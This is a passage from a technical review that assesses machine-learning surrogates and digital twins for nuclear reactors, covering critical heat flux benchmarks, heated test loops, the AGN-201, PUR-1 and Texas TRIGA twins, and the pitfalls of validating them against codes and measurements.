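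Chen and colleagues (2025), also summarized by Lee and colleagues, used operating data from a real plant to predict the average coolant temperature. They built the conservation of energy into a neural network and found that this improved both its accuracy and its performance on unfamiliar data. The use of real plant data makes this a more demanding test than the hot-leg study. But plants already measure coolant temperatures at the ends of the core, so the model adds less information than a virtual sensor would. It would be useful for forecasting the temperature or detecting a faulty thermometer.

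Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled a whole reactor system as a graph, with components as nodes and their connections as edges. Their network, combined with the system code SAM, infers the state of the whole system from a few sensors and predicts transients. They applied it to the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a retired US test reactor, and to a generic reactor cooled by molten salt. No plant of the generic design exists, so they could compare the network only with a simulation in that case.

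### When boiling stops cooling the fuel

Boiling normally cools a surface very well, because bubbles carry heat away and fresh water replaces them. Cooling becomes much less effective above the critical heat flux, where heat flux is the power passing through each square metre of surface. In a pressurised water reactor, a film of steam then covers the fuel rod, which engineers call *departure from nucleate boiling*. In a boiling water reactor, the thin layer of water on the rod can dry out. The fuel continues to produce heat in both cases, so the cladding temperature rises rapidly and the rod may fail.

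For a pressurised water reactor, engineers express the safety margin as

DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual local heat flux.

Overestimating the critical heat flux is the dangerous error, because it makes the safety margin look larger than it is. For example, if the actual heat flux is 1.5 megawatts per square metre and a model predicts a critical value of 3.0, the predicted ratio of critical to actual flux is 2. If that prediction is 25 per cent too high, the true critical value is 2.4 and the true ratio is only 1.6.

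No simple theory gives the critical heat flux accurately, so engineers use fitted formulas, such as the Bowring correlation, or a lookup table. The standard table is the 2006 one by Groeneveld and colleagues, which gives values for combinations of pressure, flow and steam quality, with an adjustment for tube diameter. Steam quality is the fraction of the flow's mass that would be steam if the water and steam were in equilibrium.

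### The Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is running a benchmark to test whether machine learning can do better than the table. The NRC supplied the data behind the table, 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, all taken in vertical tubes with steady flow and even heating.

In the first phase, participants could choose to look for better combinations of input variables before training their models. They then checked the models for overfitting and predicted the results of 560 experiments that the organisers had withheld. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, report preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Thirty of the models were neural networks and 17 were based on decision trees.

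On the withheld experiments inside the training range, the best models' errors were a third to a half of the lookup table's. For tubes wider than 16 millimetres, the widest in the training data, the best models were up to twice as accurate as the table, but many models, especially neural networks, were much less accurate than they were inside the training range. A third group of tests used very high flows that the table doesn't cover, so the models couldn't be compared with it.

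Tree-based models generally did better, both inside and outside the training range. This may be because a decision tree doesn't really extrapolate. It treats a 30-millimetre tube like the widest tubes in its training data, which works well if the critical heat flux changes little with diameter. If that is the reason, these results don't justify trusting tree-based models where the physics changes sharply.

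The organisers also varied one input at a time. Most models showed no obvious overfitting, but their predictions differed widely where there were no measurements, even inside the range of the training data. Checking that each input is within its training range is therefore not enough to show that a model was trained on similar conditions.

Le Corre and colleagues also caution that heated length is correlated with critical heat flux in the data without causing it. Nearly all the models used heated length as an input. In an evenly heated tube, energy conservation gives

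critical heat flux = G D (h_out − h_in) / (4L),

where G is the mass flow per unit area, D the diameter, L the heated length, and h_in and h_out the energy per kilogram of coolant at each end. A longer tube thus needs a lower heat flux to bring the water to the same final state. A network can exploit this relationship to score well on tubes, but it fails between fuel rods, where heating is uneven and water mixes sideways.

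The second phase is meant to address this by adding uncertainty estimates, explanations of the models' predictions, and transfer to new geometries. Phase 2A covers ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes, and Phase 2B covers rod bundles. OECD NEA (2024) expected to approve the final Phase 2 report by mid-2026, but the current schedule, in OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, puts the kick-off meeting in May 2026, the draft specifications for Phase 2A in November 2026 and the deadline for entries in September 2027. The full report on Phase 1 is due at the end of 2026.

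### From tubes to fuel rods

Before Phase 2B, Furlong and colleagues put models trained only on the tube data into CTF and tested them on 4,863 experiments with bundles of 9 to 25 rods. Some of the models are hybrids, in which a network predicts and corrects the lookup table's error.

| Median error (%) | Tubes | Rod bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9 | 23.5 |
| Network alone, without heated length | 7.6 | 20.2 |
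| Network alone, with heated length | 5.4 | 18.3 |
| Hybrid, without heated length | 6.9 | 15.5 |
| Hybrid, with heated length | 5.1 | 21.8 |

All four models beat the table on both tubes and bundles, which is strong evidence that machine learning can improve these predictions. But their errors were at least twice as large on bundles, and the model that did best on tubes did worst of the four on bundles, so results on tubes are a poor guide to choosing a model for a reactor. On bundles, even the best model was wrong by more than 25 per cent in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for the table.

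Furlong and colleagues also measured how much of the bundle data fell within the tube data. About two-thirds of the bundle cases had every input within the range of the tube data, but only 49 per cent fell inside the region enclosed by the tube measurements, or 36 per cent when heated length was included. Diameter was the main reason cases fell outside. A tube's diameter is its width, but a bundle's is an equivalent value calculated for the irregular gap between rods, so the same input has a different physical meaning.

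Part of the error comes from CTF rather than the heat-flux models. In one example, changing only the assumed mixing between neighbouring channels altered the calculated DNBR by more than 45 per cent. A better heat-flux model can't correct errors in the local flow that CTF calculates. All the methods tended to underestimate the critical heat flux, which is the safer direction, but each sometimes overestimated it.

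Fuel rods also produce more heat in some places than in others. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues, 2025) compiled 1,539 tube tests for Phase 2, 888 of them with uneven heating. The lookup table's error rose from about 20 per cent with uniform heating to 36 per cent with uneven heating, despite a standard correction. A neural network trained on the uniformly heated tests was also much less accurate on the unevenly heated ones. These calculations used an early version of the data, which was later corrected.

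Furlong and colleagues' best model, by contrast, was about as accurate in unevenly heated bundles as in evenly heated ones. It was trained with data from about 24,000 tube tests, while Bourisaw and colleagues had at most 651 evenly heated tests for training. Bourisaw and colleagues identified 187 of those 651 as confirmed or possible duplicates of the NRC's data, and prepared a version without them so that nobody would test a model on its own training data.

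### Loops heated by electricity

Researchers can check a loop model in operation on a test rig with real pumps, sensors and delays. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Texas A&M University. Four electric heaters totaling 15.7 kilowatts warm the first of three connected loops, and heat exchangers pass the heat to the other two. The twin combines a SAM model of the rig, which has 127 fluid sections, with a recurrent neural network trained on measurements from the rig.

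The network predicted temperatures in experimental transients with an RMSE of 1.42 °C, a good result given that the thermocouples in the water are accurate only to within 1 °C. However, the result applies to a rig that runs near atmospheric pressure and no hotter than 120 °C. A pressurised water reactor runs at around 300 °C, and the molten salt design that inspired the rig's layout is hotter still. Lim and colleagues also connected a language model to explain the readings to operators, but left the essential safety interlocks to a conventional industrial controller.

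DYNASTY, another test loop, is for studying natural circulation. Its heating imitates a reactor in which the fuel flows with the coolant. Price and colleagues include it in their benchmark, with simulations from a system code and readings from thermometers and a flow meter. The data cover the start of heating, before the circulation becomes steady, so they are useful for testing transient models. However, their published comparison of methods used only the simulated molten salt reactor.

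### MAGNET's heat-pipe twin

Idaho National Laboratory's MAGNET is a test bed for microreactors, which are reactors small enough for a lorry to carry. Some designs replace the coolant loop with heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a liquid metal evaporates at the hot end, condenses at the cool end and flows back. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Idaho National Laboratory Demonstrates First Digital Twin of a Simulated Microreactor* explains that electric heaters replace the nuclear core in MAGNET, and presents the twin as a step towards autonomous control.

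*MAGNET Digital Twin Demo Report* (Browning and Wilsdon, 2022) describes the first test, on 30 March 2022. The rig had one heat pipe with ten thermometers inside it. Once a minute, a machine-learning model running on a laptop forecast each temperature ten minutes ahead. If a forecast crossed a limit, the twin wrote a new temperature setting to a file. The control software rejected anything other than a number between 0 and 600 °C, and an operator then had to approve the change.

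The test plan was to heat the rig from 500 to 550 °C at 100 °C an hour, which would have taken half an hour. The twin was supposed to predict that the temperature would pass 550 °C and return the temperature setting to 500 °C. But the control screen had no option for setting the heating rate in this mode, and the rig reached 550 °C in about two minutes and 20 seconds. The twin made its prediction too late and lowered the temperature setting only about five minutes after the start. The rig cooled more slowly than it had heated, and the twin predicted in time that a reading would fall below 450 °C and raised the setting again.

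The forecasts were mostly close, though Browning and Wilsdon didn't yet have an overall accuracy figure. But three times, just after the temperature began to rise or fall, the model predicted physically impossible values. A false alarm would have done little harm here, because the twin's response was always to return to 500 °C, but it could do more harm in a system where the twin could choose any setting.

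The test also stopped at 600 °C, which was too cool for the heat pipe to work properly, because the sodium inside starts to carry heat along the pipe at around 620 °C. The twin therefore forecast the temperature of heated metal and a mostly inactive pipe. The team had also built a physics model of the pipe, but left it out because its predictions were not accurate enough. The demonstration is good evidence that the data links, checks and control commands worked together, but much weaker evidence about modelling a microreactor. Idaho National Laboratory has since published the data in *MAGNET Experiment Data* so that others can replicate the test.

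*Development and assessment of a model predictive controller* compares three predictive models for controlling a heat-pipe system when sensor readings are wrong, as they might be during a cyber attack. A simple linear model produced steadier control actions than a neural network or an autoregressive model, which predicts from past values. When the sensor errors were large, however, the linear model left the controller fewer acceptable actions to choose from.

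### The missing neutrons

Electrically heated rigs can validate models of flow, heat transfer and sensor behaviour, within the temperatures and pressures they reach. They can also expose practical faults, such as MAGNET's missing control for the heating rate. They can't show how a chain reaction responds to the coolant. The operator of a rig sets its power, but a reactor's power depends partly on its own temperature:

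ρ = ρ_rods + α_f ΔT_fuel + α_c ΔT_coolant.

Here ρ is the reactivity, ρ_rods is the control rods' contribution, and α_f and α_c are feedback coefficients, which are normally negative. Suppose the coolant warms by 30 °C as it passes through the core and the flow then halves. On a rig with constant heating, the rise becomes 60 °C. In a reactor, the higher temperature reduces the reactivity. If the power falls by 20 per cent as a result, the rise is only 48 °C. A twin trained only on the rig would overestimate the reactor's temperature rise.

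Engineers can imitate the feedback by having a computer calculate the power from the measured temperatures and adjust the heaters. This is a useful test of a controller but not of the coefficients, because the engineers supply them. Heaters also respond too slowly to imitate the fastest events. The Texas rig's control system works in steps of a tenth of a second, while a reactor above the prompt-critical limit can multiply its power several times in a hundredth of a second. The rig's motorised control rod has the same limitation, because it absorbs no neutrons and can affect the heat only through software.

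Another Idaho rig, MACS, relies on models for all its core physics. *Enabling a Physical Twin for Control Methods Evaluation* (Farber, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) describes its use to imitate MARVEL, a planned microreactor controlled by rotating drums. Real motors turn the drums. Surrogates trained on a neutron code then estimate the effect on the core in milliseconds, a system code calculates the power, and 18 strips of coloured lights display the result. Developers can use the rig to find a jammed motor, a communication delay or a mistake in the control software. If a surrogate's estimate of how strongly a drum affects the reaction were wrong, the lights would show the wrong power, and no measurement on the rig could reveal the error.

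## Which twins have run alongside a working reactor?

Idaho State University and Purdue University have each run a twin on live data from a small research reactor. Unlike electrically heated rigs, both reactors sustain a chain reaction, so researchers can compare the twins with real neutron measurements. The University of Texas publishes live data from a third reactor and is building a twin of it in stages. Companies have published much less, mostly about twins for training staff or developing new plants.

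### Idaho's five-watt reactor

The AGN-201 reactor at Idaho State University produces up to 5 watts of heat. Its core is a stack of nine disks of uranium dioxide mixed with polyethylene, about 25 centimetres across, according to Power Magazine's *Idaho Digital Twin Project Trailblazing for Nuclear*. Idaho National Laboratory began work on a digital twin of the reactor in August 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Idaho researchers develop reactor digital twin*, and unveiled it in 2023. The notes to the laboratory's code release, *Agn-201 Digital Twin*, describe the twin as the first of a fissile reactor that its developers know of. According to the notes, the code was not complex, but networking and policy were significant obstacles.

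The laboratory built the twin to study safeguards, the international checks that countries use their reactors only as declared. An inspector could use such a twin to remotely detect an undeclared experiment.

In the system described in *AGN-201 Digital Twin Concept of Operations* (Stewart, Ryan and Shields, 2024), a computer beside the reactor collects readings from the control console. A program called Jester sends them every five seconds to DeepLynx, a database in a government cloud, where the models can use them. Nothing returns to the reactor automatically. The operator must start Jester for each run and can disconnect it at any time. If the people monitoring the data at Idaho National Laboratory notice something odd, they email or phone the reactor supervisor. The system is therefore a digital shadow in Kritzinger and Karner's terms, though the NRC's looser definition would allow it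 to be called a digital twin because a twin's output can be a diagnosis.

One of the models predicts each of six signals (three measures of power, two rod heights and a temperature) from the other five. The first version, a simple neural network, failed for two reasons. The same rod heights can occur at many different powers, so the network needed information about earlier operation. It had also trained only on data from January to March 2023, and its predictions were poor in summer. More data could have fixed the second problem but not the first, so the team switched to a recurrent network.

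Another model, a surrogate trained on 196 runs of a neutron code, calculates k_eff from only the rod heights and the temperature. If someone puts a neutron-absorbing sample into the core, power begins to fall and the operator moves a rod to restore it. The real k_eff returns to 1, but the calculated k_eff rises because the surrogate accounts for the rod movement and not the sample. An unexplained rise therefore suggests that something in the core has changed.

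In normal operation, the surrogate gives a k_eff of 1.00164 when the reactor is critical, with a standard deviation of 0.00018. Stewart and colleagues treat a departure of more than two standard deviations (0.00036, or about 5.5 per cent of uranium's beta) as an anomaly. The constant error of 0.00164 matters little here because the method detects only changes. But the error equals a quarter of beta, so it would matter much more if operators used the surrogate to judge how close the reactor is to prompt critical.

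In *Selection of Sampling and Surrogate Modeling Methods for State-Point Evaluations*, Williams, Stewart and colleagues (2026) later compared ways of building such surrogates. They report that two types reproduced a detailed model's reactivity changes to within 5 per cent of beta, with a hundred-millionth of the computation. That accuracy is good, but an error of 5 per cent of beta is nearly as large as the twin's threshold for an anomaly. A surrogate that was wrong by that much at only some rod positions could cause false alarms or hide a small experiment.

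### What the Idaho twin detected

The team also used an isolation forest, a method that needs no labelled examples of anomalies. It repeatedly picks a signal and a dividing value at random and splits the readings into two groups. Unusual readings end up alone after a few splits. The method also flags ordinary startups and shutdowns, because the signals change so much during them.

In July and August 2023, the reactor's operators tested the twin by running experiments without telling the monitors. They put objects such as a polyethylene rod or cadmium foil into the middle of the core, according to Power Magazine. The monitors identified suspicious periods within 15 minutes after operations ended. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201 nuclear reactor digital twin* (2025) reports that the isolation forest detected six significant anomalies with 99 per cent accuracy.

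This was a blind test on a real reactor, which is rare in research on nuclear twins. The accuracy figure is less informative than it looks, because most readings in such a test are normal. If anomalies made up 1 per cent of the readings, a detector that never raised an alarm would also be 99 per cent accurate. The number of false alarms per day of operation would be more useful to an inspector.

Some accounts also overstate how automatic the detection was. Lim and colleagues describe the twin as the first to pilot real-time anomaly detection on a research reactor, and Power Magazine describes it as identifying security threats in real time. But Stewart and colleagues wrote at the end of the project that the twin did not yet flag anomalies automatically. Staff had to extract the data, run the analysis and send the results to the operators. A delay of minutes is acceptable for safeguards but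 would be far too long for protecting a reactor.

### Purdue's reactor and its extra rod

Purdue's PUR-1 was the first US reactor licensed for fully digital instruments and controls. Its controller monitors more than 2,000 parameters and runs on a one-second cycle, so Theos and colleagues designed the reactor's digital twin to update once a second too.

The twin has three layers. The data layer filters out noise, fills gaps and checks for faulty readings. The modelling layer contains the physics codes, surrogates and state estimator, along with tools for detecting cyber attacks. The visualisation layer shows the results to the operator on screens or in an augmented-reality headset. It also includes a language model that answers questions using the reactor's manuals, logs and live data.

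Data leave the reactor through a data diode, which lets information pass in only one direction. The twin sends its commands to CERVEROS, a separate testbed in the reactor pool with its own motor-driven rod. The rod holds indium foils in a sealed plastic container. Moving it changes the number of neutrons slightly, and the reactor's detectors pick up the change. The twin can therefore affect the chain reaction and measure the result without access to the reactor's own control rods.

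Purdue has used this setup to test automatic controllers in a closed loop, but the two-way connection is only with the testbed. By Kritzinger and Karner's definitions, the system is therefore a digital twin of the testbed but a digital shadow of the reactor.

The researchers had to find out how strongly the extra rod affects the reaction. They moved it in small steps and measured how fast the neutron signal changed, while the operator compensated with the ordinary rods. The inhour equation converts such a rate into reactivity:

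ρ = l/T + Σ βᵢ / (1 + λᵢT).

Here T is the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of 2.7, and l is the lifetime of prompt neutrons. Each βᵢ is the share of neutrons from one of six groups of precursors, which decays at rate λᵢ. With PUR-1's values, a period of 100 seconds corresponds to a reactivity of 0.00064, or about 8 per cent of beta. The measurements were less certain when the rod was above 30 centimetres, because each step there had less effect on the signal.

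### The physics models behind the surrogates

PUR-1 has no pumps to drive water through its core. Warm water rises from the fuel and cooler water replaces it. Theos and colleagues model this flow with the COMSOL software, using the Boussinesq approximation. It treats the density of the water as constant except in the buoyancy force, where

density = ρ₀ [1 − α(T − T₀)].

In this formula ρ₀ is the density at the reference temperature T₀, and α is the rate at which water expands as it warms.

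The calculation starts with the measured rod positions, reactor power and pool temperature. COMSOL calculates the temperatures in the core and passes them to the neutron code OpenMC, which calculates k_eff, the neutron flux and the heat produced at each point. OpenMC then passes the heat distribution back to COMSOL, and the exchange repeats until the two codes' results agree. When measured power changes by more than 0.5 per cent a second, the point kinetics equations are used to calculate how the number of neutrons changes over time, while COMSOL and OpenMC provide the spatial detail.

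These codes are too slow for a one-second cycle; a run of the combined flow and heat model took 8.6 hours. The researchers therefore use surrogates for k_eff and the flux, trained on about 2,500 OpenMC runs at different rod heights. Those runs cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of rod heights, since 100 positions for each of four rods give 100 million combinations.

The flux surrogate takes as input the heights of the three control rods and the testbed's rod. A neural network turns these four numbers into a coarse grid of 25 × 25 × 25 cells, then enlarges it in two steps to 100 × 100 × 100. It trains on the logarithm of the flux so that the few cells with very high values don't dominate.

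The flow and heat model has no surrogate. Theos and colleagues describe running it during operation and assume a run takes about 100 seconds. By the time the run finishes, part of its forecast is already in the past. They don't explain how this fits with the 8.6 hours they give elsewhere, so the live version is presumably much simpler. A 100-second delay is reasonable for the pool, which warms slowly.

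### How closely the Purdue twin matches the reactor

Theos and colleagues compared most parts of the twin with measurements, as well as comparing the flux surrogate with the code it replaces.

| Model output | Compared with | Average difference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMC flux | More than 60 gold foils | 6.75 |
| Flux surrogate | OpenMC | 3.62 |
| Flux surrogate | Gold foils | 17.81 |
| Pool temperature | Line fitted to earlier measurements | 1.37 |
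| Point kinetics | Recorded reactor data | 6.89 |
| Reactor power from the whole twin | Measured power over an operating cycle | 9.2 |

The OpenMC result is good, especially where the flux was medium or high, with an average difference of 2.89 per cent. However, the foils were at the edge of the core, as in the Argonne project's comparison.

The surrogate's average difference from the foil measurements was almost five times its average difference from OpenMC. OpenMC's error accounts for at most 6.75 percentage points of the difference from the foil measurements, so the surrogate must have differed from the detailed OpenMC calculation by roughly 11 per cent or more on average at the foils.

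One likely reason is that the surrogate is least accurate near the control rods, the neutron source and the edges of the modelled region, where the flux is often low and local errors reached 70 per cent. Another is that the OpenMC runs for the foil comparison modelled the foils and their holders in detail, while the surrogate gives only an average for each grid cell. An operator who wants the flux at an irradiation port should expect an error closer to 18 per cent than to 4.

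The reported average error of 1.37 per cent for pool temperature is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The fitted line starts at 26.2 °C and rises by only 1 °C over five hours, so a model that predicted no warming would not do much worse, with an average error of about 1.9 per cent. The model's average error was about 0.4 °C, more than a third of the total rise. The comparison also used points near the surface of the pool, so it doesn't test the calculated fuel temperatures.

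The test of the whole twin covered two cycles in which operators raised the reactor to 10 per cent of full power, then to 65 per cent, and then shut it down. The average error in power was 9.2 per cent, which just meets the team's target of more than 90 per cent accuracy. Theos and colleagues mainly blame the curves that relate rod height to reactivity, along with errors that pass from one model to the next.

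Their explanation is plausible because power is very sensitive to reactivity. In PUR-1, a sudden error of 0.00064 in the calculated reactivity would raise the calculated power by about 9 per cent almost at once, and the power error would then keep growing. Operators can already read the reactor's power from their instruments, so the comparison is useful mainly as a check on the models that forecast what will happen when a rod moves. The team aimed to forecast 10 seconds ahead, but the 9.2 per cent error is an average over the whole test, not the error 10 seconds ahead.

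### Fitting everything into one second

To keep up with the reactor, the twin has to receive the data, run its models and display the results within a second:

transmission + calculation + display < 1,000 ms.

The calculation time is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent models, so several fast models in a row can still be too slow. All the active models met the time limit when Theos and colleagues assumed that transmission time was negligible.

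Encryption made this harder, because sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals took 390 milliseconds on average and left 610 for everything else. The kinetics and k_eff models still finished in time, but the three-dimensional flux display sometimes did not. The flux calculation was fast enough, but drawing the picture caused a delay. This is a minor problem, because other models can use the flux as soon as it is ready and the screen can update less often.

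The margin would be smaller in a closed loop, where a command also has to travel back. If the return trip took another 390 milliseconds, only 220 would remain for calculation. The return trip might well be faster, since a command to one rod contains far less data than 2,000 signals. But 390 milliseconds is an average, and a controller must also handle the slowest messages.

### The Texas programme

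The University of Texas at Austin is developing a twin of its TRIGA research reactor, which has operated since 1992. The State of Texas funds the work through an $18.5 million initiative, described in the university's *Texas Nuclear Digital Twin Program*. The university plans to use detailed simulations to keep a faster model up to date, and eventually to have that model guide operators or control equipment. It also aims to learn how to approach the NRC about licensing such control systems.

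In *Integrated Nuclear Web-based Digital Twin Platform for the NETL TRIGA Reactor*, Seo, Luciano and colleagues describe a public website that so far lets users examine operating data, rearrange a virtual core and practise on a copy of the reactor's control panel. A neural network trained on about 20,000 simulations, each of which normally takes several hours, estimates k_eff and changes in the fuel for each core layout.

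The main physics tool, Shadowcaster, reconstructs the state of the core from past operating records. The reactor runs for only four to eight hours a day, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Shadowcaster overview*, so xenon never settles at a steady level and the rod positions needed to start the reactor vary from day to day. Shadowcaster can estimate these positions before startup.

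Seo and colleagues call Shadowcaster a digital shadow, by which they mean a detailed simulation that does not need a continuous connection to the reactor. Under Kritzinger and Karner's definition, it would be a digital model unless the data reached it automatically. Seo and colleagues describe fully coupled, real-time twins as a long-term goal and cite a 2026 conference paper by Ross and colleagues on the first validation of a real-time version. The University of Texas at Austin's *NETL TRIGA Digital Twin* reports "promising agreement" with detectors outside the core and irradiated foils, but gives no figures to compare with Purdue's.

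The state funding was originally for twins of molten salt reactors (University of Texas at Austin, *Clarno and Haas Awarded $18 Million*). No such reactor is operating in the United States, so the University of Texas at Austin and Texas A&M are each building a virtual one and giving the other team synthetic measurements from it (University of Texas at Austin, *Virtual MSRs*). This is a harder test than using data from one's own simulation, because the two teams may make different modelling choices, but it can't reveal an effect that both teams have left out.

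The Texas researchers have also joined Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to make nuclear energy cheaper and faster to develop. The university's Oden Institute values the project at $60 million, subject to government appropriations. Their involvement is a sign of continued support for their work, but it is not yet a result.

### What commercial plants and vendors have

Published accounts of commercial twins mix tools in use with research projects and plans. Theos and colleagues list several examples from industry, but none follows the core of an operating power reactor in real time. Companies may have undisclosed systems, so such a twin could still exist.

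EDF and the French reactor builder Framatome use what they call digital twins to train operators, but most of these tools are probably digital models rather than twins. EDF's clogging forecasts are closer to a working twin but are not yet in routine use.

Theos and colleagues also mention a twin for the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor. The 2022 conference paper they cite for it is titled *Digital Twins for Monitoring Construction Quality*, so it concerns building the plant rather than running it. They credit X-energy and Kairos Power with tools that make plants easier to maintain. These tools could save money, but they don't show that a model can track an operating core.

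Kairos Power's announcement, *Advanced Nuclear Reactor Designs to Get Digital Twins*, describes nine planned research projects that would share $27 million in federal funding. Argonne National Laboratory was to receive $2.2 million to reduce the operating and maintenance costs of Kairos's design through better sensors and automation. The University of Michigan was to receive $5.2 million for a twin that it would first validate on a molten salt loop on its campus and then apply to Kairos's reactor.

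In China, Gong and colleagues developed a prototype twin for the HPR1000, a commercial design for a large pressurised water reactor. It estimates the neutron flux and power distribution for online monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* calls this a real-world engineering case but says the validation used a simulation of the core, so it does not prove that a twin is in service. Theos and colleagues also list work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, citing a paper on nuclear power in space. The surrogates for South Korea's SMART steam generator are at an earlier stage.

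### From a research reactor to a power plant

The Idaho team argues in *A digital twin of the AGN-201 reactor* that basic nuclear behaviour is similar at 1 watt and at 1,000 megawatts. The same equations do describe the neutrons in both cases, but a large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, 600 million times as much as AGN-201, and that heat changes the chain reaction.

Suppose reactivity falls by 0.00003 for each degree the fuel warms. If the fuel in a power reactor is 400 °C hotter at full power than at very low power, the total effect is −0.012, or nearly twice beta. A 20 per cent error in the coefficient would then shift the calculated reactivity by 0.0024. In a small reactor whose fuel warms by 2 °C, the same error would shift it by only 0.000012, one-thirtieth of AGN-201's threshold for an anomaly. A twin could therefore pass every test at low power with a feedback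 coefficient too inaccurate to be useful in a power plant.

The fuel also changes much faster in a power plant. Fission of a gram of uranium releases about one megawatt-day of heat, so a large reactor uses about 3 kilograms a day, while AGN-201 would need only 2 milligrams for a year at full power. Xenon, fuel depletion and changes in boron would shift a power reactor's rod positions or k_eff by far more than 0.00036. A safeguards twin would have to predict these normal changes very accurately to detect a small undeclared experiment.

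The Texas reactor is a better test of feedback than the other two. Its fuel has a strong negative response to temperature, and operators can send it through short, intense pulses of power. Seo and colleagues point out that this lets researchers observe in detail how the reactor behaves in rapid transients. Its daily startups also make xenon harder to predict from one day to the next than in a power plant, which usually runs continuously. But its small core can't reproduce the uneven power and xenon swings of a core several metres across.

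A power plant generally has more sensors than a research reactor, but its staff have fewer chances to test a twin. Conventional methods for mapping power in a water-cooled core rely on about 100 internal sensors, while the Idaho models used six signals. Staff at a research reactor can irradiate gold foils, change power several times in a day or secretly insert a piece of cadmium. A power company would have to interrupt electricity production for many such experiments, and its licence might not allow them. Older plants may also need new equipment to turn analogue signals into data that a twin can use, whereas PUR-1's digital controls already provide such data.

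## How far have these models been validated?

Published error figures for reactor twins come from comparing a surrogate with the physics code it approximates, the physics code with an experiment, or the whole twin with the plant. For most models of steam generators, cores and coolant loops, researchers have compared only the surrogate with its code. That check is necessary, but it uses no measurements, so it can't show how well a model describes a reactor.

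### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A surrogate model that agrees closely with a physics code may still disagree with the reactor. At Purdue, Theos and colleagues found that their surrogate for neutron flux differed from the physics code by an average of 3.62 per cent, and that the code differed from gold-foil measurements by 6.75 per cent. The average difference between the surrogate and the measurements was 17.81 per cent.

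These figures look inconsistent, because at any one point the errors can at worst add up:

|surrogate − reactor| ≤ |surrogate − code| + |code − reactor|.

The two smaller averages add up to only about 10 per cent, but one covers the whole modelled region and the other covers the edge of the core. Engineers can combine a surrogate's error with its code's error only if both figures apply to the same places and conditions.

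Comparing the whole twin with the plant avoids this problem, but it can hide errors that cancel. For example, the coolant's temperature rise depends on power divided by flow. A twin that overestimates both by 5 per cent will get the rise right, but its fuel temperature, which depends mainly on power, will be too high.

A twin's output will also tend to match any signal used to correct it. Riva and colleagues' average error at Pavia, for example, was lower when it included the channels that had supplied the readings used for correction. A fair test uses measurements the twin has not received, or compares its forecast with what happened later.

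### How accurate is Purdue's k_eff surrogate?

Even a clearly labelled comparison can omit information a safety engineer needs. For example, Purdue's k_eff surrogate has an R² of 0.9988 and an RMSE of 0.0097. If the RMSE is in units of k_eff, a typical error is larger than the reactor's delayed neutron fraction of 0.0075.

An error of 0.0097 would also be large by the standards that apply to the reactor. The NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License* for PUR-1 treats xenon's effect on reactivity as negligible when it is below 0.003. A question in an NRC exam for the reactor's operators uses a limit of 0.005, about half that error, for the combined effect of all secured experiments.

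The two scores together suggest a less alarming reading. Rearranging the definition of R² gives the standard deviation of the test values:

spread = RMSE / √(1 − R²) = 0.0097 / √0.0012 ≈ 0.28.

Control rods could not plausibly change k_eff that much, so the researchers probably rescaled it to between 0 and 1 before training. Values spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of 0.29. The real error would then be 0.0097 times the range of k_eff in the simulations. If k_eff varied by 0.05, the error would be about 0.0005, or 6 per cent of the delayed neutron fraction. If it varied by 0.1, the error would double.

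The results for the other two kernels make this explanation less certain. The same calculation gives a spread of 0.29 for one and 0.20 for the other, although the spread should be the same for all three kernels if Theos and colleagues tested them on the same data. Rounding errors are too small to explain the difference. Readers therefore can't judge from the published scores whether the surrogate is accurate enough for any safety-related purpose.

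Reporting the error in units of k_eff, separately for rod positions near criticality, would show how accurate a surrogate is there. The largest underestimate matters more than the average error, because underestimating k_eff makes the reactor look safer than it is. Another simple check is to compare the surrogate's k_eff with 1, the true value when power is steady and high enough for the start-up neutron source not to matter. Idaho's team made this comparison for AGN-201. Theos and colleagues describe the changes in their surrogate's k_eff at steady power as negligible, but they don't say how far its value was from 1.

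### CTF4Nuclear: a benchmark with hidden answers

Developers usually choose their own tests, a problem that Price and colleagues tried to address in May 2026 with a shared benchmark, CTF4Nuclear. They argue that the problem is worse in nuclear engineering than in other fields because data from operating reactors are scarce and proprietary, researchers rarely share simulations in a standard format, and nobody has built the most advanced designs at full scale.

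Their framework extends one described by Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*. Neural networks start from random weights, so two training runs can have similar errors on the training data but quite different errors on the test data. If the standard deviation of the test error is 10 per cent of its average, a developer who reports only the best of 20 runs will typically show an error about 19 per cent below average, even though the method is no better.

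Developers can avoid this by reporting all their runs. Furlong and colleagues, for example, trained each of their heat-flux models 20 times and gave the average error with a confidence interval. In CTF4Nuclear, developers instead submit predictions for the hidden test data, and an independent referee publishes the scores on a leaderboard.

The benchmark has five datasets:

- **Molten salt fast reactor:** a simulation in which the pump speed and the cooling change in complicated ways. Price and colleagues admit that the changes are "not strictly physical". They chose them to make the flow hard to predict.
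- **Heat-pipe microreactor:** simulated transients that begin when the control drums turn.
- **Fusion coolant:** a simulation of liquid lead-lithium flowing through a magnetic field.
- **DYNASTY:** simulations of the natural-circulation loop and measurements from it.
- **TRIGA:** simulated control rod movements in the 250-kilowatt research reactor.

Price and colleagues say that both DYNASTY and TRIGA provide real experimental data, but when they describe the TRIGA dataset in detail, they mention only a simulation. As described, the benchmark contains no measurements from a chain reaction.

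Twelve tasks test each method. Two ask for a short and a long forecast from clean data. Four use noisy data, two of them asking for a forecast and two for a cleaned-up version of the data. Four allow only a little training data, and two use physical parameters that were absent from training, one inside the training range and one outside it. For most tasks the score is

E = 100 × (1 − ‖prediction − truth‖ / ‖truth‖),

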